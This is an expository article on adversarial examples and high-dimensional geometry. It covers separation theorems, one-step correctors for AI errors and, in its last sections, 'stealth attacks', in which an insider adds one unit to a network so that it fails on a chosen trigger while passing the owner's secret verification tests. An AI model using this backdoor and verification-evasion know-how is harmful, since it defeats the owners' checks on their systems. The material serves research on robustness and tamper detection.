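# Stealth attacks and high-dimensional separability: are adversarial examples inevitable?

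## What an adversarial example is, and how distance behaves in many dimensions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a different and usually wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the kind of object they show, or e-mails into spam and non-spam. In the standard case, the input is a photograph that the program had labelled correctly. The change is too faint for a person to see, but the program now gives the photograph a wrong label, such as "ostrich".

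Since 2018, several groups of mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that adversarial examples can't be eliminated, because they come from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. The same geometry means that a single plane can usually separate one data point from all the others. Engineers can use this to correct a single error in an AI system without retraining it. It also makes stealth attacks possible, in which an attacker alters the system itself so that it fails on one chosen input but still passes every test its owner runs.

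A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. A neural network turns this list into other lists, layer by layer, and bases its decision on the last one, which is often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. The numbers in this last list are called features, and the space of such lists is the feature space. Its dimension n is the length of the list, though n also stands for the number of input values when the discussion below concerns the input space. The network uses the features to compute a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where two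 classes tie for the highest score and the answer changes. The distance from an input to that surface is the length of the smallest change that alters the answer.

### The first reports

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. Attacks on simpler classifiers are older, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, also credit Biggio and colleagues with a demonstration in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched for the smallest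 weight on size that still produced the wrong label.

The attack worked on every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich" with a typical change per pixel value of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. The attacks also fooled networks they weren't designed for. Changes designed to fool a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, with a typical size of 0.14 per pixel, made a separately trained network with two hidden layers misread 48% of the digits. Random noise more than twice as large made it misread only 5%.

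In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Deliberately chosen changes about one sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers inferred that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" of the space that random sampling seldom hits. The geometry described below suggests a different interpretation.

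### Three definitions

Write x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that researchers were comparing the classifier's answer on x′ with three different things:

- its own answer on x, so that the attack succeeds when the prediction changes (the "prediction change" definition);
- the true label of x′, so that the attack succeeds when the changed input is wrong by its own true label ("error region");
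- the true label of x, so that the attack succeeds when the changed input no longer gets the label the original deserved ("corrupted instance").

All three definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate classifier and an invisible change to a photograph, so the choice of definition hardly matters in most experiments.

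The choice of definition can matter a great deal in theorems. Diochnos and colleagues work through a case where inputs are random strings of bits and a rule answers "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, and the learned rule checks those 5 and 95 more. On a random string about half of the 100 bits are 0, so an attacker who wants to change the learned rule's answer must flip about 50 bits. An attacker who only wants the learned rule to be wrong can set the 5 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". Their bounds show that 6 flips always suffice for this. The same classifier is therefore robust under the prediction-change definition and fragile under the error-region definition. Its fault is that it responds too little to changes in its input, whereas people usually think of adversarial examples as the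 result of responding too much.

The definitions also disagree about a perfect classifier. Under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples, because it makes no errors. Under the other two it may still count as vulnerable, because a small change near the border between two true classes can change an input's true class, and a perfect classifier changes its answer to match.

### How large is a small change?

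The most common measure of a perturbation's size is the perturbation length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. Another measure, the maximum change, is the largest change to any single value. Some attacks limit only the number of values that change. The per-pixel error is the squared length divided by n, which makes images of different sizes comparable.

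These measures can rank two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 values of a colour photograph by 0.01 gives a length of 3.9, a maximum change of 0.01 and a per-pixel error of 0.0001, and nobody would see the difference. Moving one value from 0 to 1 gives a length of only 1 and a per-pixel error of about 0.000007, but the maximum change is 1, the largest possible, and a sharp-eyed viewer may spot the dot. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats a limit on length as a statement of what the attacker may do, and warns against reading it as a theory of what looks similar to people.

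The comparison also depends on dimension. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the 784 values of a small digit moves each by about 9 of the 255 grey steps. Spread over the colour photograph, the same length moves each value by less than one step. At a fixed length, the per-pixel error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the length must grow with √n to keep that error constant. A claim that "arbitrarily small" changes suffice in high dimension is usually about per-pixel error. In the experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), successful attacks typically have a per-pixel error between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The AlexNet attacks of 2013, at about 0.00004, fall inside that range.

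### Three facts about many dimensions

**In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface.** Shrinking a square by 1% in each direction multiplies its area by 0.99², and shrinking a cube the same way multiplies its volume by 0.99³. In n dimensions the factor is 0.99ⁿ. So for a ball of radius 1, the share of the volume deeper than t below the surface is (1 − t)ⁿ. With t = 0.01, that is about 0.37 at n = 100 and 0.00004 at n = 1,000. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) compares this to peeling an orange, where in high dimension a very thin peel removes nearly all the fruit. A peel of thickness 5/n holds more than 99% of the volume.

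The same is true of shapes that aren't round, such as the cube of all possible images with n values between 0 and 1. The share of random images in which every value is at least 0.005 away from both pure black and pure white is again 0.99ⁿ. Each extra dimension gives a random point another chance to be close to a face of the cube, and with a thousand dimensions it is almost always close to at least one.

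**In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular.** A random direction can be written as an arrow of length 1 with n coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/n, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. If we choose the axes so that a second arrow of length 1 lies along the first axis, the inner product of the two arrows (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is the first coordinate of the random arrow. It also equals the cosine of the angle between them. Its typical size is 0.58 in three dimensions, an angle of about 55 degrees, and 0.01 at n = 10,000, an angle of 89.4 degrees.

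Two random arrows in a high-dimensional space are very rarely far from perpendicular. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) shows that the inner product of two such arrows of unit length in n dimensions has absolute value below ε with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−nε²/2). For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, fewer than 8 pairs in a million are more than 3 degrees from a right angle. By a second bound in the same paper, seven billion random arrows in 10,000 dimensions will, with 99% probability, all be within 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another.

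**A random step makes almost no progress in any fixed direction.** In n dimensions, a random step of length s has a component of only about s/√n along a direction fixed in advance. If a flat decision boundary lies at distance r from an input, an attacker who knows where it is can reach it with a step of length r. Random noise has to be about r√n long to reach it, which is 100 times longer at n = 10,000.

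*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the factor √n for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to curved boundaries. Their condition is demanding, since for purely random noise the radius of curvature must exceed the distance to the boundary by a factor of more than 5n. Even so, their estimates matched the behaviour of the deep networks they tested, so the boundaries of those networks must be close to flat in the respects that matter. They also studied cases between random noise and an unrestricted attack. If the attacker can use only a randomly chosen set of directions amounting to 1% of the dimensions, the shortest change that crosses a flat boundary is only about ten times longer than if every direction were available.

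This helps explain the 2013 result on digits, where the gap between noise and attack was a factor of 16. The crude model here gives √784, or 28, which is the right order of magnitude. Random noise can rarely cause errors even when the wrong answers don't sit in small pockets. If everything beyond a flat boundary is wrong, half of the space is wrong, yet short random steps will still rarely reach it. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves for one model of high-dimensional data that the chance of a random change causing an error falls exponentially with the dimension, even though small chosen changes succeed.

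### Concentration of measure

The three facts are cases of a more general one, called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set holds at least half of the probability, adding every point within a short distance ε of it gives a set that holds nearly all of the probability. Gorban and Tyukin trace this fact to the statistical physics of gases, where Maxwell and Gibbs in effect used it, and to Paul Lévy, who recognised it as a general property of high-dimensional geometry.

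The reason it holds whatever the shape of the set is an isoperimetric inequality. The classical version is that, among all closed surfaces around a given volume, the sphere has the least area. On the surface of a ball the corresponding statement concerns sets that cover half of it: the half-sphere is the one that grows least when one adds a margin of width ε. Any other shape, however jagged, grows at least as much. It is therefore enough to work out the half-sphere, and there the earlier facts do the work, since a typical point is only about 1/√n from the equator and a thin margin swallows nearly all of the other half. In the form that Shafahi and colleagues use, for a sphere of radius 1 and a set A covering at least half of it:

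share of the sphere within ε of A ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.4 apart, so ε = 0.1 is a short step. The formula guarantees that at least 62% of the sphere lies within that distance of A when n = 100, and at least 99.6% when n = 1,000. When n = 10,000, at most about one part in 10²² lies farther away.

This worries people because if a classifier gives an answer other than "cat" on at least half of the space, nearly every point it labels "cat" is a short step from a point it labels something else.

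But the formula describes points spread evenly over a sphere, and high dimension alone doesn't guarantee anything similar for other distributions. If the data form two tight clusters that are far apart, each with half of the probability, then enlarging one cluster by ε adds no probability until ε reaches the width of the gap. We would have to study photographs to find out whether their distribution is more like the sphere or the clusters, because the answer doesn't follow from geometry.

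### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call adversarial examples inevitable may be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim is that every possible classifier, even a perfect one, has adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for classes that spread widely enough through the space. Such a theorem cannot use the error-region definition, because under that definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Where the theorem applies to a perfect classifier, it implies that the true classes are within a short step of each other almost everywhere, which is hard to believe of classes such as cats and ostriches.

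A weaker claim is that every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. Under the error-region definition, if a classifier makes some errors and the data concentrate, then most correctly classified inputs lie close to an error. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for random strings of bits. The restriction matters little in practice, because every classifier in use makes mistakes.

The third claim is only that networks built and trained by current methods have adversarial examples. This is an empirical claim, and a different design or training method could make it false without contradicting any theorem.

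Researchers explain adversarial examples in three ways. The first explanation is that high dimension itself causes them, because concentration of measure puts nearly every input close to a misclassified one, whatever the classifier. The second is that real data occupy such small and well-separated regions that the theorems do not apply to them, and robust classifiers can exist. The third is that networks are built and trained in ways that leave their decision boundaries needlessly close to the data. The second and third are compatible, and many people hold both. After attacking 192 networks at four image sizes, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the vulnerability comes mainly from geometry and data or from network architecture.

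## Cutting one point off from all the others with a single plane

If ten thousand points are scattered at random over a square, nearly all of them have other points on every side, and no straight line can cut such a point off from the rest. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, tested this with 10,000 random points in cubes of higher dimension, using a plane instead of a line, meaning a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. With one simple recipe for placing the plane, they could individually cut off about 4 of the 10,000 points in two dimensions, 27% in ten, 95% in twenty and 99.9% in thirty.

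Bárány and Füredi had already proved in 1988 that random points in a high-dimensional ball are almost always all corners of the cloud they form, even when there are exponentially many. Donoho and Tanner found the same for normally distributed points in 2009, and asked which other distributions behave this way. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues gave an answer in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018). By then, Gorban, Tyukin and their co-workers had also shown that a short formula gives a plane that nearly always works, so there is no need to search for one. They call results of this kind stochastic separation theorems.

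### Fisher separability

Measure every position from the average of the data, so that the average sits at the origin, and draw an arrow from there to the point x. For any other point y, the inner product (x, y) divided by the length of x is the distance that y reaches along this arrow. The point x is Fisher-separable from a set of points if

(x, y) < γ · (x, x) for every y in the set,

where γ is a fixed fraction, at most 1. So x reaches its full length along its own arrow, and no other point gets further than γ times that length. A plane at right angles to the arrow, placed anywhere between those two distances, has x on one side and all the other points on the other. With γ = 0.8 the gap is a fifth as long as the arrow. With γ = 1 the gap can be arbitrarily thin.

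Fisher separability is named after the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, a rule that tells two groups apart by a weighted sum of measurements. Some points are not Fisher-separable because only a plane tilted away from the right angle can cut them off. Finding the best tilt is slow. The standard method, a support vector machine, takes between M² and M³ steps for M points, according to Gorban and colleagues. Fisher's formula needs one pass through the data and the inversion of one matrix.

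### The proof for a ball

Suppose that M data points lie in a ball of radius 1, and that a new point x lands in the ball at random, with every position equally likely. Take one data point y and ask where x would have to land for y to spoil the separation. It would have to satisfy (x, y) ≥ γ(x, x). Dividing by γ and completing the square turns this into

|x − y/(2γ)| ≤ |y|/(2γ).

The bad positions therefore form a ball centred on the line through the origin and y. Since y is at most 1 from the origin, the ball's radius is at most 1/(2γ), which is 0.625 when γ = 0.8.

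Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, so the chance that x lands in the bad ball of y is at most 1/(2γ)ⁿ. Each of the M data points has its own bad ball, and the chance of landing in at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

probability that separation fails ≤ M/(2γ)ⁿ.

The proof requires γ to be above one half, since otherwise a bad ball can be as large as the ball that holds the data.

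With γ = 0.8 again, 2γ is 1.6. In 10 dimensions with 100 data points, the bound on the chance of failure is 100/110, or 0.91, which is nearly useless. In 100 dimensions with a million data points, 1.6ⁿ is about 2.6 × 10²⁰ and the chance of failure is below 10⁻¹⁴. A bad ball in 100 dimensions can still be up to 0.625 times as wide as the whole ball, but it holds almost none of the volume.

The proof assumes only that the M data points lie in the ball. They may cluster or follow any other pattern, because only x has to be random. This helps with error correction, since an engineer needs to know little about the inputs that a system already handles well. But the result applies only if the error's position is random, rather than singled out in advance by the existing data.

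If every point must be separable from every other, the sum runs over all pairs, and the permitted number of points falls to roughly its square root, which is still large. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, calculated that 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball are all separable from one another with 99% probability.

### Distributions other than the ball

The features inside a network don't fill a ball evenly, but the same proof works for uneven distributions, provided that the density of x is nowhere more than C/rⁿ times the even density, where C is a constant and r lies between 1/(2γ) and 1. The bound on the probability of failure then becomes M · C/(2rγ)ⁿ.

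Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) give a numerical example in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*. With γ = 0.8, r = 0.75, C = 1 and 100 dimensions, the density can reach 3 trillion times the uniform density, and x is still separable from any 828,000 points with 99% probability. This limit is less generous than it sounds, because in 100 dimensions a ball of radius 0.75 has about one three-trillionth of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Data spread evenly through the smaller ball therefore already reach the limit. In 50 dimensions, the same settings guarantee separation from only 91 points.

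Other theorems replace the ball with other distributions. Gorban and Tyukin's 2017 paper covers product distributions, in which the coordinates vary independently within fixed limits, as real features seldom do. Gorban and colleagues then covered log-concave distributions, meaning those whose density has a concave logarithm. These distributions, which include the normal distribution, have a single peak and fall away at least exponentially. For all of them, the number of separable points can grow like exp(b√n), where b is a positive constant. If the tails fall as fast as the normal distribution's, the number can grow exponentially in n. The general rate can't be improved much, because Grechuk and colleagues give a log-concave distribution for which separation fails once the number of points grows appreciably faster than exp(b√n).

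The loosest condition is smeared absolute continuity. Roughly, it means that no region of exponentially small volume holds much of the probability. More exactly, there must be constants A > 0, B < 1 and C such that, in every dimension n, a point has a chance of at most CBⁿ of falling outside the unit ball or inside any given convex region, such as a small ball, with less than Aⁿ of the unit ball's volume. This must hold wherever the other points are. A later argument that high-dimensional classifiers must have adversarial examples starts from the same condition.

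The proof under this condition is different. Some plane can cut x off from the other points unless x lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Bárány and Füredi had shown that the hull of even exponentially many points in a ball can have an exponentially small volume, so under smeared absolute continuity x is very unlikely to land in it. This more general theorem guarantees that a suitable plane exists, but not that Fisher's formula finds it. The number of points it covers also grows no faster than 1.05ⁿ, which is only about 130 at n = 100.

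Grechuk and colleagues set out to improve such weak guarantees. For 500 independent coordinates with the greatest possible variance, the older formula guaranteed, with 99% probability, that 141 points would all be separable from one another. Their formula raised this to 48 million. For several standard distributions, they also found an exact bound, meaning that the expected number of inseparable pairs stays below a chosen level if and only if the number of points stays below the bound. The table gives the number of points that are all Fisher-separable from one another with 99% probability, at γ = 1.

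| Distribution | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Uniform in a cube | 11,578 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Normal | 2,075 | 14 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Exponential tails, alike in all directions | 249 | 203,805 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

The number of points grows exponentially with n in all four rows, but the rates differ so much that an engineer can learn little from the dimension alone. At n = 100, the number is nearly a billion times smaller for exponential tails than for the ball. Requiring a wider gap between x and the rest also reduces the number. For the normal distribution in 100 dimensions, lowering γ from 1 to 0.8 cuts it from 14 million to about 94,000, and lowering γ to 0.6 leaves 794.

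### Correcting an error in one step

Richard Bellman wrote in 1957 of the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that calculations become unmanageable as the number of variables grows. Later mathematicians coined "blessing of dimensionality" for tasks that become easier, and Gorban and Tyukin count separation among them. They want to use separation to repair AI systems. An engineer who finds that a working system makes a particular mistake could retrain it, but that takes time and data and may introduce new mistakes. The engineer can instead attach a corrector, a small add-on that recognises the mistake and overrides the system's answer.

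1. Run the system and save its features for each input. Mark the inputs on which it made the error, and keep a large sample of those that it handled correctly.
2. Subtract the average from all the feature lists, so that the cloud of points is centred on the origin.
3. Drop the directions in which the data hardly vary, and rescale the others until the data vary equally in all of them. This step, called whitening, turns an elongated cloud into a roughly round one.
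4. Compute Fisher's discriminant. For one error, this is simply the arrow from the origin to the error. For several, it is w = (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the errors and of the correct cases, and S₁ and S₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together.
5. Give every input a score, its inner product with w, and set a threshold. The lowest score among the errors is the natural choice, since it catches all of them.
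6. From then on, score each new input. If the score reaches the threshold, the corrector replaces the system's answer. Otherwise the answer stands.

The engineer can remove the corrector, since adding it leaves the original system unchanged. The engineer can also add a second corrector, which repairs the original system and the first corrector as a single system.

### The pedestrian experiments

Gorban and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on VGG-11, a simple, standard image-recognition network. They trained it on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 pictures without any, then tried to correct its false alarms, where it reported a pedestrian and there was none. The correctors used 4,096 features from one of the network's last layers.

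They began with single errors, picking 25 false alarms at random and building a corrector for each. Without whitening, every corrector removed its false alarm, but on average it also overrode 2.1% of the 114,000 correct detections, or about 2,400 pictures of real pedestrians. With whitening, and only the 50 directions in which the features varied most, every corrector removed its false alarm and overrode no correct detections. Making the cloud round made a large difference because the planes used without whitening would have been right for data spread evenly in a ball, and these features were nothing like that.

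A single corrector for 25 false alarms was harder to build. The plane could not cleanly separate the false alarms from the correct detections with 50 directions, but it could with more than 87. Gorban and colleagues explain that a plane has to lie closer to the origin to catch many errors, so more of the other points can end up beyond it, and extra dimensions compensate for this.

Next they filmed the streets of Nottingham. In 435 frames, the network made 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms. A corrector built on one false alarm removed it without harm. As they built the corrector on more false alarms, it gradually overrode more correct detections of pedestrians. It also removed considerably more false alarms than they had built it on, so errors of this kind must resemble one another. A support vector machine removed 13 false alarms without losing any correct detections, and its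 losses grew more slowly after that, but it caught fewer errors beyond those it was trained on.

For two public test videos, they give results only for the support vector machine. On one, it removed all 31 false alarms and lost 1 of 490 correct detections. On the other, it removed all 9 false alarms but lost 118 of 4,288 correct detections, which would do more harm than good in a self-driving car. They trained a new corrector for each video, so the removal of every false alarm mainly shows that a plane can cut off errors that somebody has already found.

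They proposed a remedy for the lost detections that needs little computation, but did not test it in these experiments. If fewer than n other points end up beyond the plane along with x, a second plane at right angles to the first can usually separate them from x. Gorban and Tyukin calculated that in a 100-dimensional ball, a pair of planes isolates a random point from 7 × 10¹⁶ others with a chance of failure below 5 in a billion. Gorban and colleagues describe later work in which the group used cascades of such pairs to remove errors in batches and to let one AI system teach another.

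The same geometry helps explain few-shot learning, in which a system learns to recognise a new kind of object from a handful of examples. If all pictures of the object lie close together in the feature space, a plane that separates one of them from the unrelated pictures will probably separate the others too. Grechuk and colleagues infer that a network which learns this way must have built a feature space where the new class is compact. Without such a compact representation, they add, learning may take exponentially many examples. The geometry does not explain how training produces such a feature space.

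### Where the guarantee weakens

The n in these formulas is the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary meaningfully, which can be much smaller than the number of features. For the pedestrian network, Gorban and colleagues applied two standard rules for deciding how many of the 4,096 directions matter. One rule gave 13 and the other 45. For 114,000 correct detections and γ = 0.8, the ball formula puts the chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 if n is 45. If n is 13, the bound is about 250, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The correctors still worked, and the one for 25 errors needed more than 50 directions, so the minor directions that both rules discard must carry information that helps to tell errors apart.

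The theory does less well on photographs of faces. Gorban and colleagues took 13,233 photographs of 5,749 well-known people and passed them through FaceNet, a network that turns a face into 128 features. They kept 57 directions and whitened the data. If the photographs were spread evenly through a 57-dimensional ball, then at γ = 0.8 fewer than one in ten million would fail to separate from the rest. In fact, 4,058 of them (31%) failed. When the researchers scaled all the feature lists to the same length, the photographs failed to separate about as often as points spread evenly over a sphere in 14 to 16 dimensions would.

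Most of the failures were between photographs of the same person, which FaceNet is designed to place close together. When the researchers counted only other people's photographs as obstacles, 55 pictures (0.4%) failed, and the equivalent dimension rose to between 19 and 27. This is somewhat reassuring for error correction, since a corrector that also acts on other pictures of the same person may well be doing the right thing. Even so, the equivalent dimension was still less than half the number of directions. At γ = 0.99, hardly any failures remained, and two of them were pairs of identical photographs filed under different names.

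Clusters are the likely cause of the shortfall, and one of several replies from Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues is a theorem about randomly perturbed data. The points can start anywhere in the ball, however tightly clustered, and each is then moved a random distance of up to ε. If the dimension is very high, each point is then separable from all the others when measured from its position before the move instead of from the overall average. Grechuk and colleagues computed bounds for 100,000 points. When ε is half the ball's radius, 1,000 dimensions are enough. When ε is a fifth of the radius, reaching 95% certainty takes 5,000 dimensions, and when it is a tenth, about 20,000. Feature lists with an equivalent dimension of 20 are far below this range.

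Grechuk and colleagues also prove a theorem for mixtures of several clusters, which are closer to what real data look like. It requires the centre of every cluster to be nearer to the overall average than γ times the typical distance of any cluster's points from that average. Broad, overlapping clusters can meet this requirement, but a well-trained classifier tends to produce tight clusters far from the average, which cannot. The group therefore advises finding the clusters first, sorting new inputs into them, and computing a separate discriminant within each. This is sensible, but the relevant dimension is then the one inside a cluster, and the theorems don't establish how large it is.

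Errors also cluster, which helps as long as each cluster is far from the correct cases. Grechuk and colleagues describe a system with one corrector per cluster and a dispatcher that sends each input to the corrector for the nearest cluster. This limits interference between correctors, because without a dispatcher every corrector scores every input and their mistakes can add up. Ten correctors that each lost 118 of 4,288 correct detections, as one did, could together override more than a quarter of the correct answers.

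Even with a dispatcher, correctors pile up over a system's life and make it harder to change. Grechuk and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a way to remove them from time to time by using the corrected system as a teacher. It labels randomly generated examples, and the original system trains on them until it gives the right answers without correctors. This would bring back the retraining that correctors were meant to avoid, along with the risk of new mistakes, but an engineer could choose when to retrain and would not have to do it for every error.

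The chosen point does not have to be an error. Someone with access to the system could pick an input that it handles correctly, cut it off with the same kind of plane and attach a wrong answer to it. The inputs on which the owner tests the system would stay on the other side of the plane, so their answers would not change. Grechuk and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can correct an AI system in this way can also attack it, and that high dimension makes both the repair and the stealth attack easy.

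## Stealth attacks: changing the network instead of the input

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) named the stealth attack and worked out how likely it is to succeed in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Their attacker has access to the system's code and might be a disgruntled member of the team that builds it. Someone who distributes altered copies of a public model has the same access, as does a firm hired to train another company's network.

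### The owner's secret test

The owner of the system keeps a verification set, which is a list of M inputs together with the outputs that the untouched system gives for them. To check for tampering, the owner runs the system on the list and compares the outputs. The attacker can change the system but has never seen the list. The attacker chooses one input, the trigger, and tries to alter the system so that two conditions hold:

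- on every input in the verification set, the output changes by at most ε;
- on the trigger, the output changes by at least Δ.

The output here is a single number, such as the network's score for one class. The attacker wants ε to be tiny or zero, and Δ to be large enough to move the trigger into a chosen class. Neither condition depends on which answers are correct, because the owner is checking only whether the system has changed.

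An attacker who had the list and could change much of the network could simply retrain it on the list plus the trigger, because a large network can be trained to give any desired answers on a limited number of inputs. The three mathematicians therefore studied a harder case, in which the list is secret and the attacker may add or change only one unit of the network.

A unit multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a fixed function. The most common function, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones as they are. A ReLU unit therefore outputs zero for all inputs on one side of a plane in the feature space and a positive number for inputs on the other side. If the trigger is Fisher-separable from the verification set, a unit that uses the separating plane adds nothing to the outputs that the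 owner checks, so ε is zero. It adds a positive number to the output for the trigger, and the attacker can scale this number up as much as necessary.

Some networks use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, that never reach exactly zero. In these networks, the added unit slightly changes every output. The attacker can make the change as small as they like, but may need very large weights to do it.

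The attacker doesn't know where the verification inputs lie in the feature space, but hardly needs to because of the separation bound for a ball. If the trigger's features fall at random in a ball that contains the features of all M verification inputs, the attack fails with probability at most M/(2γ)ⁿ. With γ close to 1, this is about M/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is about a billion for 30 features and 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128. Even with γ = 0.9, the owner of a network with 128 features would need more than 10³² verification inputs before the bound stopped guaranteeing the attacker some chance of success.

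Tyukin and colleagues conclude that the owner needs a verification set whose size grows like 2ⁿ. On their assumptions, a much smaller set will almost certainly miss the attack. The bound doesn't show that 2ⁿ inputs would be enough, since they could all be in a part of the space that doesn't trigger the attack.

### Why a small feature space is not safe either

The 2020 bound seems to leave the owner a way out, which is to keep n small. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, showed that this doesn't always work. They let the attacker choose how far out the trigger's features lie. If the verification set's features fit inside a ball of radius R, the trigger's features now fall at random on a sphere of radius δR, where δ is at most 1. If the attacker can find an input with exactly the intended features, the probability of failure is at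 most about

0.4 · M · (1 − γ²δ²)^((n−1)/2) / (γδ√n).

When δ = 1, the bracket shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, whatever the dimension. This is because the trigger is on the edge of the ball, where only a verification input in a small cap beside it can spoil the attack, and the cap shrinks as γ increases. With 10 features and 1,000 verification inputs, the 2020 bound guarantees nothing for γ = 0.9, but the new one guarantees success with probability 92%. For γ = 0.98, the new bound guarantees success with probability above 99.99%.

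This theorem has little to do with high dimension. A trigger with δ = 1 is at least as extreme as any input on the owner's list, so it isn't surprising that a plane can separate it from the rest. If the trigger's features lie outside the ball, the attack always succeeds. Dimension matters when the attacker wants a trigger that lies among the ordinary data. With δ = 1/3, γ = 0.9 and 2,500 verification inputs, the formula gives no guarantee for 20 features, but guarantees a 98% chance of success for 200.

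The attacker can also centre the sphere on the features of an ordinary image, so that the trigger resembles that image. The same bound holds if R is measured from that centre.

All of this depends on an assumption Tyukin and colleagues call reachability. An attacker can't enter features into a network directly, and has to find an input that produces them. The theorem assumes that for every point on the chosen sphere there is an input whose features come close to it, and that the attacker's search finds one. This may not hold for a ReLU layer, which never outputs a negative feature and usually outputs many zeros, so no input produces features in large parts of the feature space. The researchers therefore use only the directions in which the features can vary near the chosen image, which reduces n. They report that the search caused no significant trouble in their experiments, but they don't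 prove that it will succeed in general.

The guarantee above also depends heavily on how precisely the trigger produces the intended features. Let α be the distance by which it misses them, as a fraction of the sphere's radius. An α of 0.1 is enough to make the guarantee useless.

### Concentrational collapse

The theorem is so sensitive to α because it allows for the worst verification set an attacker could face. The owner's inputs may lie anywhere in the ball, and the risk from an imprecise trigger is multiplied by M.

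Another theorem in the same paper assumes that the verification inputs are also random and that their features are well spread, meaning that no small ball holds more than C times its share of the probability, where C is a constant. This condition is a version of smeared absolute continuity. Because of concentration of measure, most of the verification inputs then lie close to any given plane through the centre of the data. The attacker now only needs the luck that the trigger's direction doesn't lean too far towards that centre. If it doesn't, nearly all possible verification inputs are on the harmless side of the plane, so adding more of them to the verification list barely changes the odds until the list's length is exponential in n.

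Tyukin and colleagues call this concentrational collapse, since a verification set that looks large by the first theorem may turn out to be small by the second. They compared the guaranteed probabilities of success for 200 features, 2,500 verification inputs, γ = 0.9, δ = 1/3 and C = 100:

| Miss (α) | Any verification set | Random verification set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 99.0% |
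| 0.10 | none | 88.6% |
| 0.15 | none | 53.3% |
| 0.20 | none | 14.8% |
| 0.30 | none | 0.04% |

"None" means that the formula gives a negative number or doesn't apply. At α = 0.10, for instance, it gives −17.

If the attacker can vary the trigger in only 5 of the 200 directions, the guarantee for a random verification set is 67% at α = 0.01, which is lower than with all 200. At α = 0.30 it is still 33%, far above the 0.04% with all 200. High dimension makes the attack harder here because a random direction in 200 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction of the data's centre, and that isn't quite far enough away when the trigger is this imprecise. In 5 dimensions, random directions vary much more, and a good share of them point well away from the centre.

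The condition on C is strong for real networks. If most features are zero for most inputs, the data occupy a thin slice of the feature space, and a small ball around a typical point can hold far more of the data than its share of the volume. The theorem could still apply within the slice, but n would then be the dimension of the slice.

### What happened in the experiments

Tyukin and colleagues first attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The network was a ResNet, a common type of image network, and it labelled 87.6% of the test pictures correctly. The attack added one ReLU unit that received the network's 128 features. The verification set contained 1,000 randomly chosen training pictures.

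Of 20 attacks, 13 succeeded, meaning that the added unit stayed at exactly zero for all 1,000 verification pictures. This is a strict test, because a small response from the unit would not necessarily change a picture's label. The triggers looked very much like the ordinary pictures they were modelled on.

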